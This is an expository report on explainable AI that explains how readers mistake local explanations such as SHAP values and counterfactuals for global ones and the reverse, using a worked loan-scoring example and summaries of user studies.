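# How people misread the scope of AI explanations: taking local explanations as global and global ones as local

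## What local and global explanations say

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to show people how a predictive model arrives at its outputs. Its explanations fall into two broad kinds: local explanations, which describe why a model made one particular prediction, and global explanations, which summarize how a model behaves over all its inputs or a whole dataset. Readers often mistake one for the other.

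Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and an applicant it has refused receives a chart of what lowered her score. The longest bar is for her credit card balance. She may well conclude that the model weighs card balances above everything else, and tell a friend who is about to apply to pay off his card first. A bank employee answering her complaint has a different chart, which ranks features (the pieces of information about an applicant that the model takes in) by how much the model uses them across all applicants. Payment history comes first, so the employee writes that it was the main reason for her refusal. Neither chart supports the conclusion drawn from it, because hers covers only her own application and the employee's covers applicants in general. Her friend's score may depend on something else entirely, and the ranking may fit her application badly.

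The applicant made a local-to-global over-interpretation, which means concluding how the model behaves in general from explanations of single predictions that do not establish it. The employee made a global-to-local over-interpretation, which means concluding what happened in a single case from a model summary that does not establish it. Neither term covers sound inferences between the levels. For example, if a global explanation shows that a model never uses a feature, that feature played no part in any single decision.

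Someone who has a complete model in readable form, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the applicant), can explain a single prediction by following one applicant's answers to the end. A ranking or an average curve isn't enough for this, because it keeps only a small part of what the model contains. Guides for practitioners can make moving between local and global explanations look easier than it usually is. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes moving from single cases to groups of cases to the whole model, and calls the reverse straightforward because anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction.

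### Feature attributions and feature importance

Many local explanations take the form of a feature attribution, a number for each input feature saying how much it contributed to a prediction. The best-known version is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a group's joint winnings among its players. In a SHAP explanation the players are the features, and they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The value for feature *i* is

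$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, |*F*| is their number, and *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The term *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*z*) | *z*_S = *x*_S] is the expected prediction given only this applicant's values for the features in *S*, where *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant and *z* is a case drawn from the data. The square bracket is the change in the expected prediction when the value of *i* is known in addition to those in *S*.

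The applicant's features can be revealed one at a time in many different orders, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. It serves as a weight, so φ_i is the average change from revealing feature *i*, taken over all the orders. An average is needed because the change can depend on which features are already known.

SHAP values also add up. If φ₀ is the average prediction, then

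$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i$$

The SHAP values for one case sum exactly to its prediction minus the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The values divide that whole difference among the features, but they don't show what the same features do in other cases or what would happen if one of them changed.

That sum gives each feature a single number, which mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions, meaning the ways its effect depends on the values of other features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death, built on records of 14,407 people. Many of them had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but that reading added different amounts to their predicted risk because the model assigns more risk to high blood pressure at a young age than to the same reading later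 in life. One person's SHAP value for blood pressure would not show that it depends on age.

LIME, another common source of feature attributions, fits a simple linear model to the AI's predictions for cases close to the one being explained. *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that the fits around different cases may not resemble each other. It adds that local explanations were never designed for understanding a model in general, but are so common that people misuse them for it.

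Global feature importance is a ranking of features for the whole model. A frequent way to make one is to compute SHAP values for many cases and average their sizes:

$$I_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_i^{(n)}\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of cases, and φ_i^(n) is the SHAP value of feature *i* in case *n*. The vertical bars drop the sign so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. The result is the average size of a feature's contribution across the dataset. It doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers predictions, or how much it mattered in any one case. A feature with a huge effect on a few people can get the same figure as one with a slight effect on everybody, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues warn that features low in the ranking can be extremely important for specific individuals.

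Other calculations go by the same name. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), an online study with 200 participants, used two models of disease risk. It ranked the features in one model by the absolute size of their coefficients. In the other, a decision tree, it ranked them by the reduction in Gini impurity, a measure of how well each question in the tree separates high-risk from low-risk people. These rankings also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, or how it affects the prediction for any one person.

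### Average curves and individual curves

A ranking has no information about how predictions respond as a feature goes up or down. Curves do. A partial dependence plot is a curve of the average prediction as one feature is varied across a dataset. To draw it, one takes every case in the data, overwrites the chosen feature with the same value *v* in all of them, runs the model on each altered case and averages the results:

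$$\mathrm{PD}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\bigl(v,\,x_C^{(n)}\bigr)$$

Here *x_C*^(n) stands for all the other features of case *n*, which keep their real values. One then repeats the calculation for the next value of *v*. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed leaving out the averaging step. This gives one curve per case, *f*(*v*, *x_C*^(n)), which they named an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves.

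Goldstein and colleagues use simulated data to show how much an average can hide. They generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises with a feature at a slope of 5 when a third feature is zero or above, which is about half the time, and falls at the same slope otherwise. A model fitted to these data gives a nearly flat partial dependence plot, as if the feature did not matter. But half the ICE curves rise and half fall, forming a cross, and almost no single case behaves like the average.

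A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction at each value of a feature, but not whether any particular case follows that average. An ICE curve shows how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies. It doesn't show how other cases would respond or how much the feature contributed to the case's actual prediction.

Carrillo and colleagues warn in their survey that opposite effects can cancel in a partial dependence plot, but a few lines later they suggest using these plots to explain a prediction for one person. Their method is to draw a plot for every feature and read off the effect at that person's values. This works when the features do not interact, because all the ICE curves of a feature then have the same shape and differ only in height. When features do interact, the method is a global-to-local over-interpretation.

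### Counterfactuals and decision surfaces

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way to tell people what they could do about an automated decision without describing the model's internal workings. In the paper's example, a loan application fails with an income of £30,000 and would have succeeded with £45,000. The definition holds all other variables constant and favours the smallest change that would alter the prediction. One decision can have several such changes, and which is smallest depends on how one compares, say, £15,000 of extra income with two more years in the same job. Wachter and colleagues think that giving a person several counterfactuals is often more informative than giving one.

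A counterfactual explanation gives one change that would have been enough to alter the decision in this case. It doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the actual decision, or whether the same change would help anyone else. The wording can obscure these limits. In one example, an applicant is told they were refused "because" of their income, which a reader could easily take to mean that income was the main reason.

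A two-feature decision surface shows the effect of many possible changes for one person, rather than a single change. It is a map with one feature on each axis, and it shows the model's prediction for every combination of the two while the person's other features keep their own values. It doesn't show how important those two features are compared with the rest, or what the map would look like for someone else. Xuan and colleagues chose the two features for their maps at random from those with any importance at all, so being on the map did not mean that a feature mattered more than one left off it.

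### Errors about scope and errors about content

The term "two-way over-interpretation" comes from the same 2024 study by Xuan and colleagues and means inferring local information from global explanations or the reverse. They distinguish their work from two earlier papers, which they say dealt only with local feature attributions and with users who drew global conclusions from them. That description is fair to Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), who gave non-technical people SHAP values for individual loan requests in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* and examined what they then believed about the model as a whole. It fits *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) less well, because that paper is a conceptual analysis of a wide range of explanation methods and warns more generally that readers may wrongly fill in parts of the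 causal story that an explanation omits. Still, earlier work had looked mainly at the local-to-global direction, and experiments on the opposite one were missing.

In the same passage, Xuan and colleagues also mention a finding that people read too much local information into local explanations. This is a different mistake from confusing one case with all cases, but the literature tends to treat the two as the same.

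The scope of an explanation is the set of cases and questions for which it supports a conclusion, so a reader can misjudge either the cases or the questions. A scope error is a mistake about the cases, in which the reader applies a conclusion about one case to all of them or the reverse. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Location may be the most important feature in a model of house prices while size has more influence on the price of one particular home. The explanation of the model does address which feature matters most, so a reader who assumes that location decided the price of that home is mistaken only about which cases it covers.

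A content error is a mistake about the question. The reader stays with the right cases but takes one sort of information for another: importance, the direction of an effect, or what to change. SHAP values invite a content error about direction. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

where *w_i* is the model's fixed weight for the feature and E[*x_i*] is the feature's average. A negative value can arise because the feature helps and the applicant has less of it than average, or because the feature hurts and she has more of it than average. An applicant who sees only a negative bar cannot tell whether she should raise the feature or lower it, even though the bar is a correct account of her own case.

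This report is about scope errors, but many of the experiments measure content errors too. In the 2024 study, one false inference from a decision surface or a counterfactual was that body mass index and glucose were the most influential factors in "this person's result". That is a content error, since the claim is only about that person. Another false inference, based on global feature importance, was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The researchers class this as inferring local influence from a global explanation, but the statement names no particular patient, and the bar chart mainly lacks the direction of each feature's effect. According to the 2025 paper, by contrast, counterfactuals and decision surfaces don't specify how the same changes would affect *other* predictions, which is a matter of scope.

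*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) also uses "explanatory scope" in the wide sense, but its interviews make it possible to separate errors about content from errors about scope. Nine people without training in machine learning looked at SHAP values, a counterfactual and ICE curves for one credit card customer. The researchers asked which features had the biggest impact on his score, whether a given feature had helped or hurt him, which way the score would move if that feature increased, and what he could change to reach a higher score. Wrong answers to these four questions are content errors. The participants then had to predict a second customer's score from the first customer's explanations, and only this task tests whether they treated one case as a general rule. An error rate that combines both kinds of question therefore does not measure how often people confuse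 local with global explanations.

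## Why neither kind of explanation settles the other

A model with three yes-or-no features is enough to make both over-interpretations fail. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

$$\text{score}=80+20ab-60z$$

Here *a* is the loan's term (+1 for long, −1 for short), *b* is its purpose (+1 for a home, −1 for a car), and *z* is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Half the applicants want a long term, half want to buy a home, and 5% have recently missed a payment. The three features are independent. The product *ab* is an interaction, equal to +1 for long home loans and short car loans and −1 for the other two combinations, so this bank favors long loans for homes and short loans for cars.

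Across all applicants, the product averages zero and missed payments lower the score by an average of 60 × 0.05 = 3 points, so the average score is 77.

To compute the SHAP values, we reveal an applicant's features one at a time, record how each one changes the expected score, and average over all orders. If the term comes before the purpose, revealing the term changes nothing, because a long term is as likely to belong to a car loan as to a home loan. The purpose then changes the expected score by the whole 20*ab*. If the purpose comes first, the term gets the 20*ab* instead. Each order occurs half the time, so the term and the purpose get 10*ab* each. The missed payment doesn't interact with the other features, and its SHAP value is −60(*z* − 0.05), which is −57 for someone who missed a payment and +3 for everyone else.

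| Term | Purpose | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Score | SHAP value, term | SHAP value, purpose | SHAP value, missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Home | No | 23.75% | 100 | +10 | +10 | +3 |
| Short | Car | No | 23.75% | 100 | +10 | +10 | +3 |
| Long | Car | No | 23.75% | 60 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Short | Home | No | 23.75% | 60 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Long | Home | Yes | 1.25% | 40 | +10 | +10 | −57 |
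| Short | Car | Yes | 1.25% | 40 | +10 | +10 | −57 |
| Long | Car | Yes | 1.25% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −57 |
| Short | Home | Yes | 1.25% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −57 |

The values add up as they should. For a long home loan and a clean record, 77 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 100. For a long car loan and a missed payment, 77 − 10 − 10 − 57 = 0.

### From one applicant to the whole model

An applicant with a clean record and a long-term home loan sees a bar of +10 for loan term on her chart. Suppose she takes this as a general rule and advises a friend who is buying a car to choose a long term too. The friend scores 60 but would have scored 100 with a short term. A long term earns +10 on a home loan but −10 on a car loan, and the applicant's chart covers only the home loan.

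Collecting more charts may not help. A branch that handles only home loans could gather thousands, all with a positive bar for a long term and a negative bar for a short one. The rule would fit all of these charts but fail for every car loan.

Her chart would look the same under a quite different model. Take a second formula, with no interaction:

$$\text{score}=80+10a+10b-60z$$

This model also gives her 100 points. Its average score is also 77, and her SHAP values are again +10, +10 and +3. The global feature importance is identical too, since both models have mean absolute SHAP values of 10, 10 and 5.7. For her friend, though, the original formula scores a short car loan 40 points above a long one, while the second formula scores it 20 points below. Someone with both her local explanation and the bank's global ranking still couldn't tell the friend which term to choose.

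The two formulas are an example of a more general result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) starts from the set of all models that a reader considers possible. The prediction for one case eliminates every model that would have predicted something else, and the explanation eliminates those that would have had a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of cases than the models that remained after the prediction alone. SHAP values fail this test if the model could be a decision tree of any size, and counterfactual explanations fail it if the reader knows only that the model is a smooth function. The result also holds for any finite number of explanations.

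The same methods become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple, for instance that the tree has only a few levels, or that predictions can't change faster than a certain rate. The loan model poses no problem for someone who has the full table, because each of its eight explanations adds up to a score, and those eight scores are the entire model. A model with continuous features has no such complete list. Günther and colleagues prove what an explanation can guarantee, not how often a guess based on it turns out right. In many real models similar applicants probably do get similar bars, but the reader can't tell from the bars whether a given model is one of them.

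Even conclusions about the same applicant can be wrong. For an applicant with a short car loan, a longer term would lower her score by 40 points, although her bar of +10 for term could suggest that it would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, SHAP values cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise the output. Part of the reason is that SHAP values compare the applicant with the whole dataset, so they depend on how the model treats people very unlike her, even when the question is about a small change to her own application.

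### From the whole model to one applicant

The mean absolute SHAP value of the missed payment is 0.05 × 57 + 0.95 × 3 = 5.7, compared with 10 each for term and purpose. The missed payment therefore ranks last, although it lowers the score of one applicant in twenty by 57 points, nearly six times what the term contributes. An applicant with a long home loan and a missed payment scores 40. A bank employee who read the ranking and wrote that the term of the loan was a main reason for her low score would be wrong, because the term raised it.

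The ranking can mislead even more about decisions than about scores. Suppose the bank lends to everyone who scores above 50. Applicants with a clean record score 60 or 100, and those with a missed payment score 0 or 40. Missed payments, the lowest-ranked feature, then decide every application.

The averages lose both the sign of the effects and their variation from case to case. The term's figure of 10 stands for +10 in half the cases and −10 in the other half. The missed payment's figure is 5.7, but every applicant's SHAP value for it is either −57 or +3. Lundberg and colleagues avoid both losses by plotting a dot for every person instead of one bar per feature. For their model of the risk of death, the plot showed that the rare large effects always raised the risk, which a bar chart of averages could not have shown.

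Summarizing the same SHAP values in another way can reverse the ranking. If the loan features are ranked by range, the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP value, the missed payment comes first with 60 and the others have 20. *Summarize with Caution*, by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, reports the same kind of disagreement in a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the three largest attributions for only 20% of people, so telling someone that it was one of the top three factors in their prediction would be wrong four times out of five. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute value than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but made the top three for 34% of people.

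Sometimes a single ranking of features describes almost none of the individual cases. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which only feature A was useful for half the cases and only feature B for the rest, and trained a small neural network on it. They then grouped 2,000 test cases by the similarity of their local feature attributions. A had 93% of the importance in one group (953 cases), and B had 95% in the other (1,047 cases). A ranking for the whole dataset would have put the two features almost level. In the loan model, this kind of grouping would pick out the applicants with missed payments, but it would not separate the long home loans from the long car loans, because the method drops the signs of the attributions before it compares cases.

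Average curves lose information in a similar way. The partial dependence plot for the term of the loan is

$$\mathrm{PD}(a)=80+20a\,\mathrm{E}[b]-3=77$$

because *b* averages zero. The plot is flat, although changing the term moves every applicant's score by 40 points, up for half of them and down for the other half. It also depends on who applies. If three quarters of the applicants wanted home loans, E[*b*] would be 0.5 and the curve would rise by 20 points from short to long. Car buyers would still lose 40 points by choosing the long term, under a formula that hadn't changed at all.

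This happens with real data too. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to house prices in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence plot for the average age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. But the ICE curves showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. At the highest ages, the differences between the curves reached about 14% of the full range of prices.

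### How interactions separate the two levels

The loan model's flat curve and its bars of ±10 describe the same feature, and one decomposition explains both. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, split a model into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and a separate term for every interaction. For the loan model this gives

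$$\text{score}=77+0+0-60(z-0.05)+20ab$$

The two zeros are the main effects of term and purpose. Hiabu and colleagues show that a feature's partial dependence plot is the constant plus the feature's main effect. Its SHAP value, in the version they use, is the main effect plus an equal share of every interaction involving the feature (half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way one, and so on). Term's main effect is zero, so its plot is flat and its SHAP value is half of 20*ab*.

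Neither number can therefore stand in for the other, and neither fully describes the model. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, reach the same conclusion and illustrate the decomposition with a numerical example. The baseline prediction is 5. Fixing feature 1 at its actual value brings the average prediction to 10, fixing feature 2 brings it to 3, and fixing both brings it to 12. The main effects are +5 and −2. Added to the baseline, they give 8, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 4. Half of that goes to each feature, which makes the SHAP values 7 and 0. Feature 2 gets a zero because its main effect and its share of the interaction cancel, even though fixing it changes the prediction whether or not feature 1 is already fixed.

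Hiabu and colleagues argue that a local explanation that spelled out every interaction would already be a global explanation. This is true of the loan model, where the decomposition is the formula rearranged. A full decomposition soon becomes impractical for larger models, since the number of possible terms doubles with every added feature, from 8 with three features to more than a million with twenty. It is manageable only when the model's interactions involve few features at a time.

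### When an inference from one level to the other is sound

Generalising from one case to all cases is safest in a linear model, because the weight in Lundberg and Lee's formula for such models is the same for everyone. If an income £10,000 above average adds 5 points, then every extra £1,000 adds half a point for every applicant. The reader needs to know the average income as well as the SHAP value to work this out. An applicant whose income is exactly average gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it.

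Like a linear model, an additive model adds up a separate effect for each feature, but the effects can be curves. The same feature value always gets the same attribution, whatever the applicant's other features are. If a card balance of £2,000 gets +4 for one person, it gets +4 for everyone with that balance, but the attribution for £5,000 remains unknown. A feature's partial dependence plot does give each person's attribution for that feature, because the plot's height above the average prediction at any value is the SHAP value for everyone with that value.

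Interactions break both rules. The loan model is neither linear nor additive, and a long loan term gets two different attributions in it. Readers can't tell from the explanations which kind of model produced them. The two loan formulas above, one additive and one not, give the same applicant the same bars, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that a partial dependence plot alone never shows whether a model is additive. A reader has to learn this from another source, such as the bank.

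Some weaker inferences hold for any model under certain conditions. A single non-zero attribution shows that the model uses the feature somewhere, but only in some versions of SHAP. The versions differ in how they average over the unknown features. The conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee define, averages over cases that share the applicant's known values. The interventional version lets the unknown features vary as they do in the whole dataset. When the features are independent, as in the loan model, both versions give the same results.

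When features are correlated, the conditional version can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example with two features that are always equal (both 0 or both 1) and a model that outputs the first. The conditional version gives the unused feature a SHAP value of +¼ or −¼, because knowing its value is enough to know the other's, while the interventional version gives it zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same thing with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict risk of death without using body mass index as an input, and the conditional version still gave body mass index some importance.

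Chen and colleagues still prefer the conditional version for research on genes, where the aim is to learn about the disease rather than one particular model. For loan applicants they recommend the interventional version, and they tested this choice on real loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect on the prediction.

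A single zero proves much less than a single non-zero value. Liu and colleagues' feature 2 has a SHAP value of zero and still affects the prediction. People do read zeros as proof of no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero to have no effect on the survival results.

Zero global importance is much stronger evidence, since an average of absolute values can only be zero if all of them are. It rules the feature out everywhere if the features are independent, but may not if they are dependent. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model of two features in which all the data lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring clearly depends on feature 1, yet the interventional SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of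 it. This is possible because the calculation combines feature values from different cases, so it also uses the model's predictions for combinations that never occur, and a designer can choose those predictions to make the SHAP values zero. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, and prove that the model doesn't use a feature that has zero importance across all the combinations this can produce.

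The sample matters as well. If the bank based the calculation on only 20 applicants, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them had missed a payment, in which case the feature would get an importance of exactly zero.

When a feature's importance is small but not zero, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound on average error. Suppose a model has *d* features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If one feature's importance on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores that feature differs from the model by a mean squared error below *d*²ε. In the loan model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound for the missed payment is 3² × 0.057 = 0.513. This bound is too loose to be useful, because guessing 0.5 for everybody already gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Even a tight bound would limit only the average error, which can be small while a few people's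 scores are far off.

A mean also limits how many cases can have a large attribution. By Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, the share of cases with an absolute SHAP value of at least *t* is at most the mean absolute value divided by *t*:

$$P\bigl(|\phi_i|\ge t\bigr)\le \frac{I_i}{t}$$

For the missed payment and *t* = 57, this gives 5.7/57 = 10%. If more than a tenth of applicants had attributions that large, they alone would push the mean above 5.7. The true share is 5%. An employee who knows the mean can therefore say that such large effects are uncommon, but not whether the applicant on the phone has one. If the chart shows only the order of the features, without numbers, the employee can't tell even that such effects are uncommon.

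### The ecological fallacy

A similar mistake in statistics is the ecological fallacy, in which people draw conclusions about individuals from data about groups. Okeson and colleagues mention it in their warning about averaged attributions. Robinson (1950) gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using the 1930 US census. Across states, the correlation between the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals, the correlation was +0.12. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people, but they had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. For race and illiteracy, the correlation was positive at both levels but much stronger across states (0.77) than among individuals (0.20).

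The reverse mistake, often called the atomistic fallacy, is to draw conclusions about groups from data about individuals. Robinson's figures illustrate it too, since anyone who knew only that immigrants were less likely to be literate would have wrongly expected the states with the most immigrants to have the most illiteracy.

The two over-interpretations only partly resemble these fallacies. Robinson compared correlations at two levels, but mean absolute SHAP values are a different kind of quantity from the SHAP values of one case because they lack the sign. Local-to-global over-interpretation also tends to rest on less evidence than the atomistic fallacy does. A survey of individuals covers many people and can establish how two things are related among them, whereas a loan applicant usually has only her own chart.

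The biggest difference is that a bank with the model can run it again, while a researcher with only state totals often has no way to recover the individual data behind them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again, instead of using feature attributions, when someone has a definite question, such as whether changing one feature would alter the prediction. In the loan model, two runs with different terms would show how the term affects a particular applicant's result, and eight runs would settle every question about the model. Larger models need many more runs for a general answer, but a question about one change to one application still takes only two. The applicant usually can't do this herself because she has the chart but not the model.

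## From single predictions to beliefs about the whole model

Even so, an applicant may form a view of how the bank scores everyone else. Researchers usually test such views by forward simulation, in which a person studies some predictions with their explanations and then predicts what the model will output for a new case. Many also ask people how confident they are, because someone who predicts wrongly but knows they were guessing has not over-interpreted the explanations.

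### Learning a loan model from SHAP values

Chromik and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, a study of SHAP values and loan requests, in two versions. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI. In one version, 40 people from a university mailing list worked through the tasks on a video call with a moderator. In the other, 107 crowd workers, nearly all with a university degree, did the tasks alone.

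The participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd lending platform. A random forest of 100 decision trees used seven features, including gender, credit history and number of dependents, to predict each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Five features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so the model could distinguish only 384 kinds of borrower.

A spreadsheet-like screen listed 16 loan requests at a time, with the predicted risk for each. Red shading marked features that raised the risk, blue marked features that lowered it, and stronger colors showed larger SHAP values. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points, relative to an average risk of 32%. Participants could sort the rows, load 16 other requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model predicted.

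The crowd workers first spent five minutes looking only at predictions. Everyone then had up to ten minutes with the SHAP shading, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked in general, took an eight-question test, and finally saw the model's answers next to their own. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features the model used, a 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they understood the effect of every individual value, including interactions.

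| Average self-rating after | Moderated (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP values at first raised the crowd workers' ratings of their own understanding. By the end, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values. The crowd workers' final average was also lower than their average before seeing any explanation.

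In six of the eight test questions, participants read a description of a new borrower and chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, from 0–20% up to 81–100%. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or the safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give about 1.86 right answers. The moderated participants averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. Their answers were on average 1.07 and 1.22 ranges away from the right one, compared with 1.7 for guesses. The crowd workers were more confident than the moderated participants, although they did slightly worse and had spent only 3.8 minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with 9.8.

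Chromik and colleagues attribute the falling ratings to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do until a test shows otherwise.

### How single cases turned into rules

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored the table. They started with the colors. One went down each column looking for "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the rows and quickly loaded new samples. He soon said that credit history corresponded to the prediction regardless of the other features, but a few samples later he found a borrower who didn't fit that pattern.

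Most participants then used outliers like this one as a guide. They copied an unusual borrower into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared two borrowers side by side. All six realized that the features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much, and some said they couldn't tell when an outlier justified a general conclusion.

Participants tended to remember rules that were too simple. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which ignored the role of another feature, such as gender. Recommending a long loan term to everyone is the same mistake if the term's effect depends on the purpose of the loan. Some participants assumed that a feature would always push the risk in one direction, for instance that risk would keep rising or keep falling as the number of dependents rose. When it didn't, they called the model illogical.

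These comments are the most direct evidence in the study of local-to-global over-interpretation, though they come from only six people. They also show people correcting themselves. One participant dropped his theory about credit history, or at least doubted it, because he could load more cases.

### What the falling ratings measure

The ratings are harder to interpret. Among the crowd workers, they hardly changed while people wrote their explanations and took the test, then fell by a full point when people learned their scores. Getting about five of eight answers wrong is a reason for anyone to rate their own understanding lower, whatever kind of explanation they studied. A group given a global explanation might have lowered its ratings just as much, but the study had no such group.

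The moderated participants' ratings fell most, by 0.65 points, when they wrote down how the model worked, before anyone had told them whether they were right. At that stage, 48% of them lowered their rating. Only a quarter of the crowd workers did, and the change in their average was not statistically significant. Chromik and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation shows people the gaps in their understanding only if they put real effort into it.

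Low test scores don't prove that the early ratings were too high, either. People who give a rating a little above 4 are mainly claiming to know which features matter more than others. On the test, they had to give the predicted risk to within 20 percentage points, and they could rank the features correctly and still get most of those questions wrong.

Scores above chance suggest that people learned something from the local cases, but it is unclear how much of it came from the SHAP values. The crowd workers took no test after the first stage, when they had seen only predictions, so their later scores have no baseline. Some of what they knew may have come from the predictions, the simulator, or common sense about who repays loans.

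Even someone who generalized carefully from the 16 borrowers on the screen would have been working from an unrepresentative sample. Chromik and colleagues drew four borrowers from each combination of predicted and actual outcome, so the model was wrong about half of them, although it was wrong about only 17% of the cases in its validation data.

The study therefore gives good evidence that people can explore many local explanations, feel they understand the model fairly well, and then predict its behavior poorly. It doesn't show that local explanations cause more overconfidence than other kinds of explanation.

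### Feeling able to generalize

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared four equal groups of French adults, 400 people in total. All of them imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The first group received no explanation. The second saw a SHAP-style chart of how much each of six features had contributed to the refusal. The third saw two counterfactual explanations, one for the loan amount and one for its duration. The fourth received a table showing the points for every feature and the total needed for approval, which together amount to the complete model.

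Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they could predict the algorithm's output for another loan application. Afterwards, they answered two test questions about how a change would affect the decision.

| Explanation | Felt able to predict (1–7) | Right answers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| SHAP-style chart | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.36 | 0.56 |
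| Full table of points | 5.02 | 1.22 |

People with the SHAP-style chart felt more able to predict other applications than people without an explanation, but scored practically the same on the test. People with counterfactuals also felt more able, but scored significantly worse. Only the table of points improved both how able people felt and how well they scored.

The SHAP-style chart helped people understand their own refusal, but it didn't make them better at predicting what would happen if the facts were different. When John-Mathews asked whether the installment rate and the years in employment had counted for or against the application, people with the chart averaged 1.52 correct answers out of 2, compared with 1.36 for those with the table of points and 1.06 for those without an explanation.

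However, people rated a statement about another loan application, while the test questions were about what would happen to their own application if they owned life insurance instead of a car, or if the bank had approved more of their loans in the past. Someone could misjudge both changes and still predict decisions about other applicants fairly well, so the test is closer to a check for content errors than for scope errors.

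Common sense could also mislead people on one of the questions, because in this model life insurance made approval less likely. The counterfactual explanations covered only the amount and the duration, so they gave no information about either feature in the test. John-Mathews suggests that they did harm by drawing attention away from everything else. Alternatively, people who had seen how little they knew about the other features may have chosen "I don't know" more often, which counted the same as a wrong answer.

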